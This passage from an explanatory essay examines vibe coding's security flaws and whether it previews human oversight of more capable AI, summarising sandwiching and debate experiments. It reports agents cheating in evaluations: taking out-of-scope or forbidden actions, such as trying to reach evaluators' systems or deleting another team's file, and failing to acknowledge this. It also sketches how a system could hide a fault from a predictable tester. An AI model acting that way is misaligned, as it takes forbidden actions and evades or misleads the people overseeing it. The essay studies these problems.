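Official advice in the UK also puts much of the burden on the developers of AI coding tools. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the RSA security conference in March 2026 that they must design and train the tools from the start not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, he also saw vibe coding as a chance to improve on manually written software, which he called "consistently vulnerable".

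The NCSC has also asked how fixed technical limits could contain code that turns out to be unsafe, and what controls a platform needs if it hosts AI-written services. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC sees a role for AI in writing tests and keeping records of likely threats up to date. The NCSC also raised the possibility that AI-written code will one day run under tighter restrictions than today's most secure products. Platforms can ignore these recommendations and open questions because they are not legal requirements.

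#### Outside inspection

The owner could also pay a security tester to attack the site before patients use it. The tester doesn't have to read the code, and can try attacks the owner wouldn't think of, such as changing the requests the browser sends in the background. This is the only substitute here that replaces her judgement with a human expert's. She has to trust the tester's skill, but she can ask for references, and a good tester can demonstrate a flaw to her, for example by bringing up a stranger's appointment on the screen.

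An inspection covers the site as it was on the day. If she asks the agent for a new feature the next morning, the change may remove a safeguard the tester had confirmed. Repairs need testing too. Wiz kept finding open tables after each fix to Moltbook. A sensible compromise might be to pay for an inspection before launch, save the tester's successful attacks as automatic tests, and pay for another inspection whenever the site starts handling a new kind of sensitive data.

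### Who is responsible

Coding agents do most of the design and building, but many leave security review, deployment and maintenance to the user, who often lacks the knowledge to do any of it. Deng and colleagues call this "responsibility misalignment". Lovable similarly treated its customers' open databases as the customers' responsibility.

Data-protection law in the UK and the EU also requires the owner to keep patients' information secure, whoever or whatever wrote the code, because her practice decides why and how to use that information. A company that stores the data for her has its own security duties, but they don't remove hers. The legal publication Lawfare warns that the weak security and lack of quality checks in vibe coding may create legal risks more generally.

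There is a good case for holding the owner responsible, since she chose to collect the data and publish the site, and only she knows who should see which data. If publishing carried no legal risk, she would have less reason to pay for a tester or keep sensitive notes off the site.

But a duty she can't carry out does little to protect her patients. She can't tell whether an access rule is correct, while the platform could test the rules on every site it hosts and fix a bad default for all its customers at once. It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the fault. The platform doesn't need to know anything about physiotherapy to catch a login that accepts any password. But unless it asks the owner, it may have no way to know that only the therapists, and not the receptionist, should see clinical notes.

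## Does vibe coding preview the oversight of more capable AI?

The owner of the physiotherapy practice makes the final decision on work she can't judge. Researchers who study scalable oversight expect people in general to be in the same position as AI systems overtake human experts. Zhou and colleagues treat vibe coding as an early case, in which a strong AI system does the work and a weak human supervisor steers it. They add that users may be weak supervisors not only because they lack expertise, but also because they lack the time to spell out what they want or check a long piece of work.

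The argument that vibe coding previews the oversight of more capable AI has five premises:

1. Overseers accept work on its visible results.
2. Some faults that matter do not show in those results.
3. These overseers cannot find the faults by trying harder.
4. They go on accepting the work because doing so usually pays.
5. People who supervise more capable AI will be in the same position.

The argument could support the modest conclusion that people will accept work they cannot check from advanced AI. It could also support the stronger conclusion that present flaw rates predict future failures, so that if 91% of vibe-coded applications have a vulnerability today, advanced AI will fail about as often. The modest conclusion could be true even if the stronger one is false, because unchecked work may still be sound.

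The first two premises have good support, from the students in Replit who rarely opened the code and from the SusVibes features that worked but were insecure. Both also apply outside software. For example, a contract can read well and still lack the clause the client will need in a dispute.

### Help for people who can't judge the work

Effort alone doesn't reveal these faults. In Virk and Liu's study, marketing staff missed serious flaws despite warnings and a bonus. But an overseer can get help, for example from an agent that tells her how to make a hidden fault show on the screen. So the third premise is true of people working on their own, and experiments are needed to find out how far AI help can change that.

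Vibe coding suits such experiments because experts can still judge the code. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the method now known as sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She had observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to have more information about illness than the average person but didn't reliably give the best advice it could. It tended to imitate whatever kind of text the prompt resembled. Cotra wanted to know how people can get a model's best work on a subject when it has more information than they do, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

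The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who grade the outcome. The experts don't help before the grading. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code would try to bring a coding model up to the standard that software engineers could have reached with it.

Expert grading lets researchers catch mistakes that the non-experts missed. If a method of oversight keeps passing this grading, on many tasks and with people of different skill levels, there is some reason to rely on it for tasks that no expert can grade.

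Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered four-option questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read. They could freely question a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

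| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model reasoning in steps, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it, but they did not beat the experts. They found it useful to ask the assistant for single facts before asking for an answer, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, which exposed inconsistencies.

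The study had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group for being too good without help, since the experiment needed non-experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody does for a vibe coder. The assistant also made people overconfident. When the four-person vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

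#### Why the teams did so well

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and offered a less encouraging explanation. Perhaps people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A rough calculation shows how well that strategy would work. Suppose a person knows a share k of the exam answers and guesses the others, with one chance in four of being right. To score 57.2% alone, she must know about 43% of them:

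k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If she then accepts the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

or 75.6%, almost exactly what the teams achieved. The match is partly luck, because the model may do worse on questions that people find hard, and the participants did question it at length. But a team can evidently beat both its members without ever catching the model in a mistake. On a question about access control, the owner's k is close to zero, and this strategy would leave her exactly as reliable as the agent.

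Recchia and colleagues also found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. That may only mean that harder questions led to longer conversations.

They then ran an experiment of their own in which prior knowledge would help less. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants scored 55% before consulting the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting every first answer would have scored 75%.

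People did catch some errors. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, often by getting it to contradict itself. In 20 of those 72 cases, though, the model had changed to the right answer during the conversation. The overall score also implies that people failed to accept roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers. Someone who can't tell good work from bad will reject some good work along with the errors she catches. For the owner, this would mean asking the agent to change an access rule that was already correct.

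In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong.

#### Two advisers who disagree

More elaborate methods, such as debate, may do better. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, on the theory that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Across all its experiments, 507 people served as judges, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

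Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead had a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, so it finished only nine points ahead, a gap that could be chance with about 100 people per experiment on average. Its final accuracy was also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence did better, at 65.3%.

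Debate between AI systems might work better for code than for general knowledge, because a system that claims the code has a flaw can demonstrate it. For example, if it claims that patients can open each other's appointments, it can give the site's owner a link, and she can click it to see whether a stranger's appointment opens. A system arguing that the site is safe can't prove it this way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in AI-written code, though the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* proposes tiers of oversight, in which AI tools assist a human or automated overseer who supervises the coding agent. Shared blind spots, like those of the AI reviewers in SecPRBench, would limit how much the extra tiers could help.

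No one seems to have run the experiment that would test the third premise most directly. Researchers would give coding agents to people who can't program, randomly assign those people to different kinds of help, and have security testers attack the resulting applications. Zhou and colleagues' sandwiching study left the supervision of code to future work. Deng and colleagues' audit used expert graders but had no controlled comparison between builders.

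### When skipping the check makes sense

Many vibe coders are right not to check, so the fourth premise is not an accusation of carelessness, though it can sound like one. A hidden defect does almost no harm in a page that picks a film for the evening. Most projects on Lovable probably have hardly any visitors, and their makers would waste money on a security test.

Even for the booking site, skipping the test may be rational for the owner. Suppose a test costs £1,500 and finds four out of five serious flaws. There is a 30% chance that the site has such a flaw and a 10% chance that somebody exploits it if so. A breach would cost the owner £20,000 and her patients £80,000 between them. The test then saves her, on average,

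0.30 × 0.10 × 0.80 × £20,000 = £480

so she would lose money by paying for it. Counting the patients' losses as well, it saves £2,400, and somebody ought to pay for it. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Accepting unchecked work pays for the person who accepts it partly because other people carry most of the risk.

People who skip checks on a film-picking page may behave quite differently when they supervise an AI system that runs a power grid, so much of what vibe coders do is poor evidence about oversight when the stakes are high. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked serious work more closely than prototypes. The argument is stronger where some people gain and others bear the risk, because that split could easily recur with advanced AI. A company that deploys an unchecked system first may win the market, while a failure would mostly hurt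 others.

Stakes can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. The owner might build the site as an experiment for ten patients she knows well and have 2,000 on it a year later. Nothing on her screen would show that the risk had outgrown her checks, and because the site had always worked, she would see little reason to start checking. Even experts who can judge the work look less closely as failures become rare.

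### Who will supervise advanced AI

Most of the people who supervise more capable AI will be unlike the owner. Many will be specialists with staff, test equipment and a budget, and they will know the literature on how oversight fails. Anyone defending the fifth premise therefore needs to give a reason to think that these supervisors' expertise won't be enough.

Some AI safety researchers' plans involve delegating their own work to AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues for using AI to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because human researchers may be too few and too slow. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers going further and having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors. They would also make the strategic decisions,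 since people could no longer control sufficiently capable systems by other means. Anyone who carried out that plan would knowingly be accepting work they couldn't check.

Carlsmith expects some of this work to be harder to judge than the rest. Some alignment research looks like ordinary science, where experiments eventually expose a bad idea, and he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating that. Other parts are conceptual, and people can test them only by thinking about them. Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. A human supervisor would then be like the owner looking at her calendar when judging the experimental work, and like the owner looking at her access rules when judging the conceptual work.

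Breaking a hard question into easier parts doesn't always produce parts that a person can judge reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each part. One part might be to judge how much evidence an experiment provides about whether a new AI system is scheming against its developers. Experts may well disagree, and if they misjudge it, the whole safety argument could fail. It is still unclear how much alignment research contains such parts.

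The supervisors of very capable AI would be worse off than the owner in one respect. She could hire a tester to show her that her approval was a mistake, but if a system surpasses every human expert at a task, nobody can do the same for its supervisors. Cotra considered this problem in an appendix to her proposal. She saw no particular reason why a method that had worked for many tasks and for people at several skill levels should stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

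Vibe coding plausibly previews the oversight of slightly more capable AI, but the evidence is less supportive for larger steps in capability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for a backdoor in code. Oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

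### Omission and concealment

The flaws in vibe-coded software are mostly omissions. None of the failure modes in the audit of live applications involved an agent trying to plant a flaw. In the replay experiment, agents sometimes pointed out the risk they had failed to address.

A different worry about advanced AI is that a system might conceal what it has done, which can make checks less effective. Suppose one of a site's 100 pages leaks patients' records and a tester examines 20 of them. If the agent forgot a safeguard on a random page, the tester has a 20% chance of finding the leak. If the agent left the leak on purpose and knew which 20 pages the tester would examine, it could use another page, and the chance would be zero. If the tester chooses the pages secretly and at random, the chance is 20% again. Overseers who had practised only on honest omissions might never learn to take that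 precaution.

Cotra accepted a version of this objection. Her critics worried about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well during testing and does harm once it has the chance. She conceded that sandwiching experiments weren't designed to detect this, but guessed that milder treachery would appear first and that researchers could study it. She also thought that a significant share of the danger comes from more mundane failures, in which people train a system on what looks good to them. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is an example, because training against a weak check produced wrong programs that were harder to catch, even though the system need not have intended to mislead anyone.

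#### Agents that cheat

By 2026, the line between omission and concealment had become less clear because agents sometimes cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to pass, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

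The models' reports were unreliable. When AISI asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either. AISI doesn't conclude that the models intended to deceive, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The intention makes little practical difference to an overseer who can't judge the work, because she can't rely on either the visible result or the agent's account of it.

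Other evaluators have found similar behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of past tests and described agents that solved tasks using information they shouldn't have had, including on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

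How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for hazards, measures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario he describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so someone who had asked for more space would have seen the result they expected.

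These results weaken the reply that present flaws are only honest omissions, but they don't show agents plotting against their users. Taking a forbidden shortcut to finish a task is different from sabotaging it. They also don't show that the problem grows with ability. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list.

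A low rate still adds up if agents do a lot of work. At 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent tasks is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

or 55%. Everyday tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, in which case the true figure would be lower. The cheating that does occur may also be harder to find as models improve, which is AISI's main concern. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. The converse is less safe, because a model that behaves well in a small test could still act differently when more depends on the result.

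### Why flaw rates are a poor forecast

The strong conclusion depends on flaw rates staying roughly constant as AI improves. They fell in Endor Labs' tests, where the secure share of the Claude models' working code more than tripled, but a stronger model brought no improvement in the replay experiment. Flaw rates also vary with the wording of the request, so no single rate describes even the agents of 2026.

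The rates are also the wrong measure for a forecast because they count only faults in web applications that a skilled tester can find with today's methods. A forecast about advanced AI would have to cover faults in other kinds of work, including some that no tester could find, and account for the amount of work. If the share of tasks in which agents hid faults fell to a tenth of its current level but the number of tasks rose a hundredfold, ten times as many tasks would contain hidden faults.

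The modest conclusion requires only that visible results stay good enough for people to keep approving the AI's work, and better AI makes that more likely. It doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

### Compilers, doctors and mechanics

A natural objection is that vibe coding is nothing new, and advanced AI needn't be either, because people have always relied on work they can't judge. Programmers trust compilers, the programs that translate their code into instructions a processor can run, and almost nobody reads the output. Patients trust surgeons, and drivers trust mechanics. The physiotherapist's own patients can't tell whether she has chosen the right treatment.

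The comparison with compilers is the weakest of these. A programming language has a detailed definition of what each valid instruction must do, so anyone can check whether a compiler has made a mistake. A compiler also normally produces the same result from the same code and settings, and its many users find bugs for one another. The owner's request that patients should "see their appointments" has no such definition. The agent has to interpret it, and may do so differently on the next attempt. Her site is also the only one running its code, so no other owner will come across its bugs.

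Compilers can't be fully trusted either. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could secretly add a backdoor to a login program without leaving a trace in the code that people read. He concluded that people have to trust whoever made the tools.

Doctors and mechanics are a closer match. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence qualities, which a buyer can't evaluate even after normal use. If a surgeon removes an appendix, the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Economists now call such products and services "credence goods", to distinguish them from goods that a buyer can assess either before buying or through use.

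The booking site has features of all three types. The owner can see at once which day the calendar starts on, and she will find out whether the site loses bookings by using it. Its access control is a credence good, because she could use the site for years without learning whether it worked.

Darby and Karni were especially interested in sellers who both diagnose a problem and repair it. A mechanic who says that the brakes need replacing earns money from replacing them, and the driver can't easily tell whether the work was necessary. A coding agent is in a similar position when the owner asks whether her site is secure, particularly if the platform charges for each request.

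Markets for credence goods still function because customers can rely on more than their own judgement. A commenter on Cotra's proposal was less optimistic, arguing that business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know the business have written contracts together for centuries, and the results are still usually worse than what a business owner trained in law could produce. Trust in experts works tolerably well, but it has supports that AI-written software mostly lacks.

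Of these supports, coding agents come closest to having a track record. Millions of people have used them, and public benchmarks now measure some of the faults that users can't see. But a user's own good experience is evidence only about the faults they can see. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record is weaker evidence about an agent than about a surgeon, who is the same person from one year to the next.

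Licensing doesn't help the owner. In the UK, she has to register with a professional regulator to call herself a physiotherapist, but nobody needs a licence to build the site that stores her patients' appointments. This was also true when people wrote all the code. Mechanics don't need a licence either, but most British cars over three years old must pass an annual safety test, whatever the driver knows about brakes. A compulsory check before a site could hold patients' data would work the same way.

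Liability may matter most. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 people act as buyers and sellers in a laboratory market. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved the results considerably, while letting them build a reputation had little effect. With vibe-coded software, the buyer tends to be responsible for flaws, which gives the platform less reason to prevent them.

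People also judge experts by their motives. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A researcher who can't fully check a colleague's result may still have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Similar evidence is harder to get about an AI system, especially since models don't reliably report their own cheating.

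More capable AI would strain each of these supports. An examiner can license a surgeon because other surgeons know what a good operation looks like, but nobody could set or mark an exam in work that no human understands. A court can order a company to compensate patients whose records it leaked, but if the company relied on faulty AI-written safety research and the harm was large enough, there might be no one able to pay.
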